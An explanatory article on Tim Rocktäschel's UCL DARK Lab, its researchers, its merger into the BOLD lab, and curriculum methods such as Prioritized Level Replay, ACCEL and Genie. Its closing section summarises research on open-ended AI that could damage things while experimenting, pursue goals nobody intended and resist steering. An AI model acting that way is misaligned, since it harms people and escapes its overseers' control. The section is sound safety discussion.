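# Tim Rocktäschel's UCL DARK Lab: Its Work, Its People and Its Influence on Open-Endedness Research

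## What was the DARK Lab, and what became of it?

The Deciding, Acting and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab was a research group at University College London (UCL) that worked on reinforcement learning and, increasingly, on open-endedness. Tim Rocktäschel started it in the late 2010s and led it with Edward Grefenstette while both held jobs in industrial AI labs. The group stayed small. Its people page lists eight doctoral students of its own since 2019, a handful shared with neighbouring groups, and a larger number of master's students. From 2022 Rocktäschel also led a team on open-endedness at Google DeepMind. In 2026 DARK joined four other university groups in a national lab, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD).

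### Reinforcement learning and open-endedness

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. A child learns to ride a bicycle in much the same way. The right movements are hard to put into words, but the child can learn from the difference between how staying upright and falling over feel. Because the agent tries to increase its total reward over time, it can learn to accept a loss now for a bigger gain later.

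The famous example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of move 37 in one game, a move no human would have played. Roberta Raileanu, who now leads the DeepMind team, used the example in a talk covered in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). She pointed out that the reward in Go is easy to define because a player either wins or loses. In most of science, somebody first has to decide what counts as progress.

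Open-endedness is the property of a system that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. In cooking, for example, people keep inventing dishes, sometimes using techniques developed years earlier for very different ones, and anyone can learn the new recipes. Television static also changes constantly, but it isn't open-ended because there is nothing in it to learn. Raileanu used the computer as an example. An engineer in the 1800s could not have made one by building a bigger abacus. The missing part was the vacuum tube, whose inventors wanted to amplify radio signals.

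Ordinary reinforcement learning falls short of this. Parker-Holder (2022) observed in *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has mastered a single game has nothing left to learn. Under his working definition, a learning system is open-ended if it keeps learning "new, interesting things" for as long as present-day computing power allows. He admitted that this may seem vague but thought it precise enough to rule out most existing systems.

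Researchers mostly train agents in simulators, and Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, described how easily the agents overfit, learning the quirks of the simulator instead of the skill. Randomising the simulator doesn't fix this. The more ways there are to vary a maze or a racetrack, the less likely the agent is to learn anything from a random variation, so a person or a program has to choose which variations to use.

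### Founding

Rocktäschel's doctorate, also at UCL, combined neural networks with logical rules for processing text. He turned to reinforcement learning in 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists two jobs that began in August 2018: a lectureship at UCL and a research scientist post in the London office of FAIR, the AI research arm of Facebook (now Meta).

The lab dates back to the same month. Minqi Jiang was visiting Oxford that August at the invitation of a friend, the researcher Jakob Foerster, who introduced Jiang to Rocktäschel. Jiang recalls that Rocktäschel was "just about to start his new lab at UCL". Jiang began a doctorate there in 2019 and spent the first year as DARK's only student, alongside UCL's natural language processing group. The earliest master's students on the lab's alumni list also date from 2019. The lab's founding can reasonably be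 dated to 2018, when Rocktäschel arrived to set it up, or to 2019, when it had students.

Grefenstette's role is less clear. He had co-founded a start-up, Dark Blue Labs, and worked at DeepMind before moving to FAIR, where he led research on reinforcement learning. He co-advised Jiang, and Parker-Holder thanks "Tim and Ed" for welcoming him to the group. UCL made Grefenstette an honorary professor. He was therefore a leader of DARK from its early years, and "co-founder" is a fair description, although Jiang remembers hearing about it in 2018 as Rocktäschel's lab.

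### What the lab set out to do

On its homepage, the UCL DARK Lab said it studied complex open-ended environments with "a constant stream of novel observations without reliable reward functions". Agents in such environments often have to "create their own curricula", meaning they decide the order of their training tasks.

Each of these conditions causes problems for the standard method. If the surroundings keep changing, an agent can't rely on memorised solutions. If the reward is unreliable, trial-and-error learning has no dependable guide. For example, an agent rewarded only for finding the exit of a large building may wander for thousands of steps with no sign that it is getting closer. And if no human has arranged the tasks from easy to hard, the learning system has to arrange them itself, which is the job of the missing chooser in Jiang's simulators.

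The homepage also lists external knowledge, natural language and hard exploration problems. The first two explain the "Knowledge" in the lab's name and carry over from Rocktäschel's earlier career. His invited talks show how the emphasis shifted. In 2020 and 2021 he spoke about bridging the "knowledge gap" in reinforcement learning and about NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for every attempt. He, Grefenstette, Raileanu and others had turned it into a training environment. In 2025 he gave a keynote on open-endedness and the automation of innovation at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

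The students' work covered more topics than the mission statement. Of the four papers that the lab announced in February 2024 as accepted at ICLR, one was about controlling a simulated humanoid. The other three dealt with fine-tuning or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. RLHF still relates to the lab's mission, because it usually uses a learned model of what people like, and such a model is a good example of a reward function one shouldn't rely on too heavily.

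### Two employers

Rocktäschel always held an industry job alongside his UCL post. He stayed at FAIR until April 2022, by then managing its London reinforcement learning team, and joined DeepMind the following month. UCL promoted him to associate professor in 2021 and professor in 2023. Grefenstette left FAIR for the language-model company Cohere, then returned to DeepMind as a director of research.

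Some of the students also split their time. The FAIR–UCL PhD Programme let doctoral students work at both the company and the university. *Yihong Chen*, a profile of a graduate from a neighbouring UCL group, describes it as "jointly hosted with Meta AI". Mikayel Samvelyan joined DARK in 2020 and did his doctorate "at FAIR and UCL", according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024). Jiang wrote that the joint affiliation with Meta "largely enabled" the questions in his own thesis.

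Meta helped partly by giving the lab access to more collaborators and mentors than a new lecturer with one student would normally have. Jiang thanks more than a dozen collaborators at Meta by name. Raileanu had interned under Rocktäschel at FAIR in the summer of 2019 and returned to Meta as a research scientist in 2021. Her CV (Raileanu, 2026) lists Jiang, Samvelyan and a third DARK student, Yingchen Xu, among those she mentored at FAIR in 2022, along with a fourth, Robert Kirk, who was an intern.

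Computing power must have mattered too, though its role is harder to trace. In one set of maze experiments, Jiang trained agents for 250 million steps and repeated the training ten times for each method, because reinforcement learning results vary widely from run to run. Work on that scale is difficult on a university budget. However, the acknowledgements don't distinguish between the contributions of Meta's hardware and its staff. Not everyone in DARK came in by this route, either. Kirk, Laura Ruis and Akbir Khan belonged to a UCL doctoral training centre in AI.

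The arrangement makes it hard to decide how much credit DARK deserves, because many of its papers are also Meta or, later, Google papers, with authors who held two affiliations at once.

### The team at Google DeepMind

According to his CV, Rocktäschel led DeepMind's Open-Endedness team from May 2022. He became a director in November 2024. DeepMind was interested in the subject before he joined. In 2021 its "Open Ended Learning Team" published a paper on generally capable agents, with Raileanu as a co-author. DeepMind's job advertisement for Rocktäschel's team, *Research Scientist, Open-Endedness*, describes the aim as systems that produce "unbounded complexity" and can surprise "both our learning agents and human observers". It lists fields including evolutionary computation, multi-agent systems and world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions so that an agent can train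 or plan using those predictions.

Jack Parker-Holder, one of the team's best-known members, took his doctorate at Oxford under Stephen Roberts, not at DARK. As a doctoral student, he interned at FAIR in London with Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, worked closely with Jiang, and became a regular in the DARK group. He joined DeepMind in 2022 and thanks Rocktäschel for the opportunity. He held the title of honorary lecturer at UCL alongside his Google job, and his guest page on the TWIML AI podcast's site, *Jack Parker-Holder*, lists both.

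Michael Dennis also went on to DeepMind, but he came from outside the lab, having studied under Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jiang credits him with bringing decision theory and game theory into the thesis. At DeepMind he joined the Open-Endedness team and worked on the first two versions of Genie, its world model, according to *Michael Dennis*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme in AI safety research.

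DARK and DeepMind's team overlapped but were separate groups. DARK's four faculty members, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette, Parker-Holder and Raileanu, all worked at DeepMind by 2025. Rocktäschel designed a UCL course called Open-Endedness and General Intelligence in 2024, and Raileanu taught on it the following spring. Both also supervised the same student, Nathan Herr. But DeepMind's team hired from well outside UCL, and DARK's students wrote many papers unconnected to Google.

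Raileanu moved from Meta to DeepMind in May 2025 and has led the Open-Endedness team since taking it over that October, before the upheavals of 2026.

### The merger into BOLD

By April 2026, Rocktäschel had left Google and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, according to *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026). He kept his chair at UCL. His June 2026 speaker biography for London Tech Week, *Tim Rocktaschel*, still lists him as DARK's principal investigator and describes his Google post in the past tense.

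The same month, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, announced two new AI labs. UCL leads one, SOFAIR, under David Barber. DARK became part of the other, BOLD, which Foerster directs from Oxford. BOLD brings together five groups: Foerster's FLAIR and Shimon Whiteson's WhiRL at Oxford, DARK and Laura Toni's LASP at UCL, and Antoine Cully's AIRL at Imperial College London. According to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, the plan is for the academic leads to combine their labs and run BOLD as "one focussed entity".

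Much of BOLD existed informally before it was funded, which helps explain why DARK partnered with Oxford rather than with its own university's lab. Foerster had introduced Rocktäschel to his first student, and the two later co-supervised doctoral students at Oxford. Rocktäschel had done his postdoctoral work in Whiteson's group. Jiang had been a visitor at FLAIR and had taken advice from Toni, and Samvelyan counted Cully among his close collaborators.

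Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts the government's contribution to BOLD at £30 million, half of a £60 million investment over six years. But UKRI describes the total as "up to" £60 million, with about £8 million for each lab at first and the rest dependent on an assessment in autumn 2026. BOLD will therefore receive the full £30 million only if that assessment goes well.

The research programme has three pillars:

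- **Beyond backpropagation.** Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network: it traces an error at the output back through the network and adjusts each connection according to its share in the mistake. BOLD wants alternatives that need less computing power, memory and energy.
- **Human-centric learning and discovery.** This covers systems that work with people, including "co-scientists" that help a research team generate ideas and test them.
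- **Embodied learning.** Here the aim is robots and other physical systems that adapt in the real world with little data and only the computing power they carry.

DARK's old aim survives only partly in this. Embodied learning is the closest match, since a robot outside the laboratory constantly meets new situations and seldom gets a clear score. The second pillar is automated discovery, a main interest of Rocktäschel's by 2025, but it keeps people involved, whereas Recursive wants a system that improves itself without them. Nothing in DARK's mission statement closely resembles the first pillar, and the lab's students trained their agents with backpropagation, the standard method. Although "open-ended" is still in the name, the pillars don't include self-made curricula, the most distinctive item on DARK's homepage.

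Some of the difference probably reflects who is paying. Foerster argued publicly that Britain can't outspend the largest technology companies and should look for a cheaper way to build AI, and BOLD promises to release its software and model weights openly. DARK had dealt with the same shortage of money by having its leaders and some of its students work inside those companies. BOLD also works with industry. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* lists Nvidia and AMD as partners for computing power, and the firms Iconic and Lendable among the funders of student places.

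## How did they turn open-endedness into working methods?

DARK's researchers first needed an environment that an agent couldn't exhaust. Then they looked for ways to choose what the agent should practise in it. Later, at DeepMind, several of them worked on models that generate environments from scratch.

### Hard environments: NetHack and MiniHack

In 2020, most training environments were complex or fast, but not both. StarCraft and Minecraft offer plenty to learn, but they take a lot of computing power to run, and an agent may need billions of steps. Simpler games run quickly, but an agent can sometimes beat them by rote. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Go-Explore, then the best program at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game responds to the same moves in the same way every time, so Go-Explore could memorise the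 moves that led back to a promising spot and continue from there.

That doesn't work in NetHack, which builds a new dungeon for every game. The game runs fast because it draws everything with text symbols. The player descends through more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet, then has to escape and get through five final levels. There are over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, which interact in odd ways. For example, to reach Medusa the player has to cross water, which rusts armour and may hide a kraken. Greasing the armour deals with both problems. Medusa's gaze is still deadly, but the player can cover their eyes with a towel or hold up a mirror. Most people learn such tricks from a wiki, and the team suggested that agents might use it too.

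Küttler and colleagues would consider the game solved only if an agent won ten times in a row, with a random character each time, in dungeons it had never trained on. The longest human streak was then 61 wins, though not necessarily with random characters. The team thought machine learning would not reach this standard "in the foreseeable future" and recommended comparing agents by their in-game score, even though an expert can win with a low score. Their own agents learned some basics after training for a billion steps. With one type of character, the agents found the stairs to the next level about 77% of the time.

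In the full game, it was also hard to tell whether an agent had died because it explored badly, forgot something or was unlucky. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) provided a toolkit for building small custom tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules. Researchers can use it to study one skill in a single room.

NetHack later became a test for language models too, as part of *BALROG* (2024), the lab's benchmark of games for language models and for models that also process images. Unlike the agents of 2020, these models were probably trained on a good deal of NetHack advice. But a winning game can still take hundreds of thousands of steps, with few rewards to show which decisions were good. *BALROG* describes this as a particular problem for agents that learn from scratch.

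### Prioritized Level Replay

Researchers usually picked an agent's training levels at random. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, used the agent's prediction errors instead. Their method, PLR for short, works like this:

1. Before each attempt, the program randomly decides whether to use a new level or one the agent has already played. With a fixed set of levels, replay becomes more common as the agent sees more of them.
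2. The agent plays the level and learns from it as usual.
3. The program scores the level by how badly the agent predicted its own reward.
4. It ranks the levels by score and gives the highest-ranked ones the best chance of a replay.

The score relies on something that many agents already have: a running estimate, V, of the reward still to come. After each step, the program can check this estimate:

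δ = r + γ · V(next position) − V(current position)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent expects 5 points, then finds a shortcut and expects 8. If it receives no reward at that step and we ignore the discount, δ is 3. For each step, PLR adds up the errors from that step to the end of the attempt, giving later ones less weight, and takes the absolute value of the total. The level's score is the average of these values over all steps.

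A large error means that a level is worth replaying because the agent's predictions are worst for levels it is just beginning to solve, where its results keep changing. The agent soon learns to predict failure correctly on levels that are far too hard, because it always fails them, and it predicts success correctly on levels it has mastered.

There is one complication. A score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, and the agent may have improved a lot since then. PLR therefore gives some extra weight to levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. The chance of replaying level i is

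P(i) = (1 − ρ) · S(i) + ρ · C(i)

S(i) is the level's share by score, and C(i) is its share by staleness, which is the number of attempts since the agent last played it divided by the total for all levels. The number ρ sets the balance between the two. The share by score is

S(i) = (1/rank of i)^(1/β) ÷ the sum of (1/rank)^(1/β) over all levels

where a lower β favours the top-ranked levels more strongly. With four levels and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Dividing each by their sum gives 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The table adds staleness, assuming that the agent played the levels 10, 20, 30 and 40 attempts ago.

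| Rank | Share by score (β = 1) | Share by staleness | Chance of replay (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 10% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 24% | 20% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 16% | 30% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 12% | 40% | 14.8% |

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which is much more extreme. The top level of the four would then get 99.9% of the score-based share, and the bottom one would be replayed almost entirely because of staleness. This may be why PLR only helped when it used both the score and staleness parts of the formula.

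The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. On average, PLR scored 128.3% of what the same learning algorithm scored with randomly chosen levels. The previous best method, Raileanu's technique of altering the images that the agent sees, scored about the same, at 129.8%, and the two together reached 176.4%. The gains varied by game, with PLR alone nearly tripling the score in *BigFish* but making almost no difference in *Dodgeball*.

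In a separate set of mazes, Jiang and colleagues found that PLR moved gradually from easy levels to hard ones without being given their difficulty. In the hardest set, agents using PLR with 6,000 training levels did better than agents that sampled at random from about 4 billion.

### From replay to regret

PLR worked, but its designers had no theory of what kind of agent it would produce. They later based one on regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score. If the best possible score on a racetrack is 900 and the agent gets 600, its regret is 300. An impossible level has zero regret, because no agent could have done better. Regret is therefore a better guide than difficulty alone, since a program that looks for the levels where the agent scores lowest will often produce impossible ones.

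Michael Dennis and others had already used regret in PAIRED, a 2020 method. One program builds levels for two agents and is rewarded with the difference between their scores. It gains nothing from an impossible level, since both agents fail. But the level-builder also has to learn by trial and error, which is slow and often goes wrong.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that PLR could work without the trained builder. A random generator proposes levels, and replay selects those with high regret. Jiang and colleagues analysed training as a game between the agent and the programs that choose its levels. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An agent that learns only from the highest-regret levels follows a minimax regret policy at that equilibrium, which makes its largest regret on any level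 as small as possible.

The original PLR didn't qualify because the agent also learned from new, random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that this could raise its worst-case regret above the ideal by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible scores, where p is the share of replayed levels. If half the levels are replays, this limit equals the whole range and so gives no useful guarantee.

Their solution was to let the agent play new levels only so that the program could score them, without learning from them. In a car-racing game, the new version did significantly better than the original on 20 test tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits, despite learning from half as much data. In mazes, both versions beat PAIRED with less than a tenth of the training.

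The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is seriously limited, because it applies only at equilibrium and nobody has shown that training gets there. The method also depends on the random generator producing useful levels by chance, which becomes less likely as the agent improves and the number of possible levels grows.

ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), addressed the second problem by keeping the replay system but making new levels by editing old ones. In a maze, ACCEL can start with an empty room. After the agent trains on a level, the program adds or removes a few blocks, or moves the goal, and has the agent try the result without learning from it. If the estimated regret is high enough, the new level joins the collection, and the program can edit it again later. ACCEL relies on similar levels having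 similar regret, so that a small change to a useful level often gives another useful one. Samvelyan, a co-author, later applied a similar process of editing and selection to language model prompts in Rainbow Teaming.

The researchers then tried the agents on mazes about ten times larger than those in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53%, against 25% for PLR, and the other methods failed. The successful agents had learned, roughly, to follow one wall. ACCEL also beat PLR at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk over rough ground, although on the most extreme terrain the robot succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR. ACCEL needed a single graphics processor, whereas earlier evolutionary methods typically needed a cluster of computers. The researchers warned that larger spaces of levels might need a way to keep the levels diverse, which ACCEL lacked.

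DeepMind used level replay on a larger scale to choose tasks for its Adaptive Agent. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained this agent in XLand 2.0, which generates 3D worlds and games to play in them (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). The agent can attempt a task several times and keeps its memory between attempts, so it can experiment first and then use what it learned. Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel were co-authors.

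### Do the scores measure regret?

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result on each level. Researchers rarely know this, so they estimate regret instead. Jiang and colleagues proposed two estimates in 2021. Positive value loss averages the agent's prediction errors, counting only those where the result was better than the agent predicted. MaxMC subtracts the score the agent currently predicts from its best score so far on the level.

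In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that neither MaxMC nor positive value loss worked well. Co-author Jakob Foerster had also worked on the 2021 paper and on ACCEL, so the criticism came partly from the methods' own designers. They took an agent trained with PLR to steer a simulated robot and collected 2,500 levels, from ones it never solved to ones it always solved. MaxMC slightly favoured levels that the agent already solved often. Positive value loss was a little better at finding levels that the agent could still learn from, but it was so noisy that it also picked many the agent had mastered. As a result, much of the agent's training was wasted. They thought this was probably because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its rewards accurately.

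They proposed scoring each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it:

- At p = 0.1, the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- At p = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value.
- At p = 1, it is 1 × 0 = 0, because the agent has nothing left to learn.

A level the agent never solves also scores 0. The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The program tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and mixes them with random ones for training.

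This rule beat the earlier methods in all four environments where Rutherford and colleagues tried it. The advantage was clearest on each agent's worst levels. For the single robot, average success across random levels was about the same whichever method they used. They also tried a close approximation of true regret in a setting where they could calculate it and exclude impossible levels. It did about as well as p(1 − p), which suggests that the theory was sound and the problem was in estimating regret.

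PLR and ACCEL did beat random sampling in their original tests, but it is now less clear why. The criticism applies less to the first version of PLR, because its score was never meant to measure regret. p(1 − p) works only if every attempt ends in success or failure, so it can't score a racetrack on which the agent gradually gets faster.

Researchers still use replay. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls PLR "widely adopted and extended" and uses PLR's mix of scores and staleness to choose levels. It also lists positive value loss and MaxMC as typical scores, two years after *No Regrets*. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same replay rule for agents that train inside a world model.

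### Worlds generated by a model

The curricula described so far all choose among variations that a programmer has allowed for. When ACCEL edits a maze, for example, it can only produce another maze. DeepMind's Genie project aimed to remove this limit by learning from video how to generate environments.

Videos of games don't record which buttons the player pressed, so a model trained on them can learn to continue a video, but nobody can play it. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) got around this by training the model to infer the actions from the video. One part of the model takes the frames so far and the next frame, and summarises the change as one of just eight codes. A second part gets only the earlier frames and the code, and reconstructs the next frame. Since the code is the second part's only information from the next frame, training pushes the codes to capture the most important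 changes, such as the character jumping or moving left.

A separate part of the model then learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, the player supplies the codes. The player doesn't know at first what each code does, but can learn because its effects are consistent. Bruce and colleagues trained the main model on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. The model could turn a photograph or a child's sketch into something playable.

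They also tested whether the codes could help train agents. They used the model to label videos of an expert playing *CoinRun*, a game that was almost certainly not in its training data, and trained an agent to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples linking the codes to real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the expert's actual button presses. But the worlds were barely usable, because Genie produced about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames.

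Parker-Holder and Dennis were core contributors to Genie. The paper credits the concept to Parker-Holder, Rocktäschel and Ashley Edwards. Edwards had published work on learning from hidden actions in 2019, so one of Genie's main ideas came from outside DARK.

The later versions improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2 that December. It turned a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Dennis and Rocktäschel all worked on it. Genie 3 was the first to run in real time, at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that it creates a world from a text description, keeps it consistent for a few minutes, and can remember details from up to a minute earlier. A user can also type changes, such as new weather. Parker-Holder was one of the main contributors, and Rocktäschel is acknowledged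 for guidance and support.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe world models as a route to an "unlimited curriculum" for agents. They placed SIMA, an existing DeepMind agent, in Genie 3's worlds and gave it goals to pursue. This showed only that an agent could act in those worlds, not that it could learn something there and use it elsewhere. Genie 3 also has no information about the agent's goal, so the reward has to come from another source, which brings back the problem of unreliable rewards that DARK started with.

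In January 2026, Google opened a prototype for creating and exploring such worlds to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Genie 4 followed in October, after Rocktäschel had left the company. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) list sound, better physics and more natural human movement among its new features. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini models help keep the world coherent, and users can add characters or move the camera by typing. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers have access so far.

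Google acknowledges that objects and details in Genie 4 can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). An extra tower may not matter much to someone exploring a castle, but drift could matter more for training, because PLR assumes that the program can return an agent to the same level. If the level has changed, its old score may no longer be very useful.

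## Why did the group think open-endedness was the path to superhuman AI?

By 2024, members of DeepMind's Open-Endedness team thought open-endedness mattered for much more than training agents in games. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) would have to be open-ended. By ASI they meant an AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel were among the eight authors, all at DeepMind. It is a position paper, with a definition and an argument but no new experiments.

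### Novelty and learnability

Earlier definitions of open-endedness often relied on words like "interesting", which people understand differently. Hughes and colleagues based their definition on prediction instead. A system produces a series of outputs, called artifacts, and an observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. In one of their examples, the artifacts are a research lab's papers and the observer is a student at another lab.

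Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E mean the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the student stops reading, then whichever future paper we pick, a still later one would surprise the student more.
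- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the earlier papers the student has read, the better they can predict a given later one.

Some invented error scores show how the conditions fit together:

| The student has read | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 papers | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 papers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 papers | 3 | 5 | 7 |

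Novelty makes the errors grow from left to right, and learnability makes them shrink from top to bottom.

Television static doesn't count as novel, because once a viewer has learned that every dot is equally likely to be black or white, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to random channels, each with its own pattern, every switch may surprise the viewer. But the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

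DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which used a form of level replay, meets the definition of open-endedness only for a while. The artifacts in this case are copies of the agent saved during training, and a human tries to predict what each copy can do. At first the agent kept gaining new skills, in an order that made sense. After about a month of training its skills began to level off, even though it had 25 billion possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues call such a system "finitely" open-ended and thought it would need richer tasks and a larger network to keep gaining skills.

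AlphaGo is their example of a system that keeps finding new strategies. Experts found its moves surprising but could study them and do better against it, and further training then produced strategies that beat them again. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, though. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy would never see anything new, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from AlphaGo's play. A system also doesn't have to explore everything to count as open-ended. Other researchers beat programs modelled on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

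The definition still depends on a judgement about what is interesting, which is now made by choosing ℓ. A student predicting the fonts in the lab's papers would judge their open-endedness differently from one predicting the methods.

### The argument about superhuman AI

The argument in the paper goes roughly like this:

1. An ASI can do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. Making discoveries is one of the things humans do, and they keep building on what they have already found.
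3. An ASI must therefore be able to keep making discoveries that humans wouldn't have predicted.
4. For an ASI to be useful and safe, humans must be able to understand its discoveries.
5. Such an ASI is both novel and learnable for humans, which makes it open-ended.

The argument depends most on its premise about human understanding. An AI could be superhuman without people being able to follow what it discovers. For example, it might design drugs that work for reasons no chemist can grasp. It would be superhuman at chemistry, but it wouldn't be open-ended for chemists, because they couldn't learn from its designs. Hughes and colleagues reply that superhuman intelligence will interest humans only as far as they can learn to understand it. That is a reason to want a superhuman AI to be open-ended, but it doesn't rule out building one that isn't.

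The argument also doesn't say how to build an ASI. For that, the team relied on a forecast that making models larger and training them on passively collected data would soon bring diminishing returns. They believed that discovery depends on experience. A scientist tries something, sees what happens and adjusts, but people rarely write down the whole process, so the text used to train models mostly contains the results. A model trained on a fixed dataset will also eventually stop surprising an observer who has learned everything in that dataset.

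The team acknowledged that their argument is complicated by companies retraining models on new data and by a model's ability to combine ideas from its prompt in new ways. The forecast is now hard to check because the leading companies have added a lot of reinforcement learning. Hughes and colleagues had recommended reinforcement learning as one route, so this development is at least consistent with their view.

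### Foundation models and Promptbreeder

Earlier open-ended systems eventually reached the limits of their domains. AlphaGo can't do anything except play Go. POET, a 2019 program that evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that crossed them, would stop once its agents could handle every terrain its designers had allowed for. A much broader space, such as all possible computer programs, avoids this limit, but nearly everything in it is worthless.

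Hughes and colleagues thought that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, could provide what open-ended systems had lacked. These models have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting, so they can suggest sensible variations on an idea and help judge which ones deserve more work. The two abilities serve as the mutation and selection that an evolutionary algorithm needs. World models such as Genie could supply new tasks.

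Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, had already tried the evolutionary route, with Rocktäschel as a co-author. Their program evolves the instructions that a language model receives before it answers a question:

1. A person provides a description of the problem, some general "thinking-styles" and a set of mutation-prompts, which are instructions for rewriting other instructions.
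2. The model uses these to write a population of candidates. Each usually has two task-prompts, which tell the model how to answer, and one mutation-prompt.
3. The program tests the task-prompts on practice questions with known answers.
4. The better candidates survive, and the model rewrites their task-prompts to make new candidates, often by following their mutation-prompts.
5. From time to time, the model also rewrites a mutation-prompt.

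A task-prompt might start as "Solve this problem", and a mutation-prompt might be an instruction to add advice for a beginner. One instruction that Promptbreeder evolved for mathematics began "Show all your working."

The program never scores a mutation-prompt directly, but one that produces good task-prompts tends to survive along with them. Promptbreeder can therefore improve how it improves prompts. It beat the best existing prompting methods on a range of arithmetic and commonsense tests without changing the model's weights.

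However, Promptbreeder judged the model's prompt variations by their results on practice questions, for which a person had already decided what counted as a good answer. The model itself also never changes, so better prompts can improve its results only so far. Promptbreeder is good evidence that a language model can handle mutation, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can decide what is worth discovering.

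### Safety and control

Hughes and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to the dangers. A system that explores by acting in the real world could do damage while it experiments, or pursue a goal that nobody intended. People may not understand what it makes, and they may struggle to steer it because many open-ended systems have no clear objective that a designer could change. Even if each part is safe, the combination of AI systems and human institutions might not be. The team described solutions to these problems as "minimum specifications" for a system worth building.

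They also expected safety and usefulness to go together. A system is no longer open-ended for people once its discoveries become too complex for them to learn from. But this only changes what we call the system, which could keep making things that nobody understands.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone could predictably control a creative system and still benefit from its creativity. The best reply, in the 2024 paper, is that a system nobody can steer may produce obscure theorems or useless proteins, so its developers have a practical reason to learn how to steer it. This is only a partial answer, since a developer could steer a system towards profitable discoveries and still miss a dangerous one.

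The most direct criticism uses the team's own definition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, point out that novelty requires something less predictable always to lie ahead. Unpredictability is therefore part of what makes the system open-ended, and developers can't remove it like a bug. A safety check may also go out of date. If R(t, T) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact T, and ε is the most they will accept, the problem is that

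R(t, t′) ≤ ε but R(t, t*) > ε, for some t < t′ < t*.

In other words, an artifact that looks safe is no guarantee for the ones that follow.

One objection is that unpredictable systems aren't necessarily dangerous. Few people could predict AlphaGo's moves, but it could only place stones on a board. A system that only writes proofs for a computer to check could surprise mathematicians for years without accessing anyone's files. Sheth and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a drift away from human values, and they recommend restricting what such systems can do. Their argument is much stronger for agents with access to email or laboratory equipment, because nobody can list all the possible failures in advance.

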